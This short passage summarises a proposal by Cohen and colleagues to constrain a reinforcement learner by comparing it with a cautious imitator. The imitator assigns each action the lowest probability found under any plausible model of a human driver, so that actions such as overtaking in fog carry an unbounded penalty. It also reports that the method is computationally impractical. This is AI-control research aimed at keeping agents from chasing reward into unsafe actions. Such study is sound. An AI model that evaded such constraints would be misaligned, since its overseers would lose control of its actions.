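Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which in practice means comparing the learner with the imitator that asks for help. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible account of the driver. If even one account rules out overtaking in fog, that probability is zero, and no reward can outweigh the penalty for doing it. According to a summary of the paper, this imitator still requires too much computation, so any practical version would have to approximate it.
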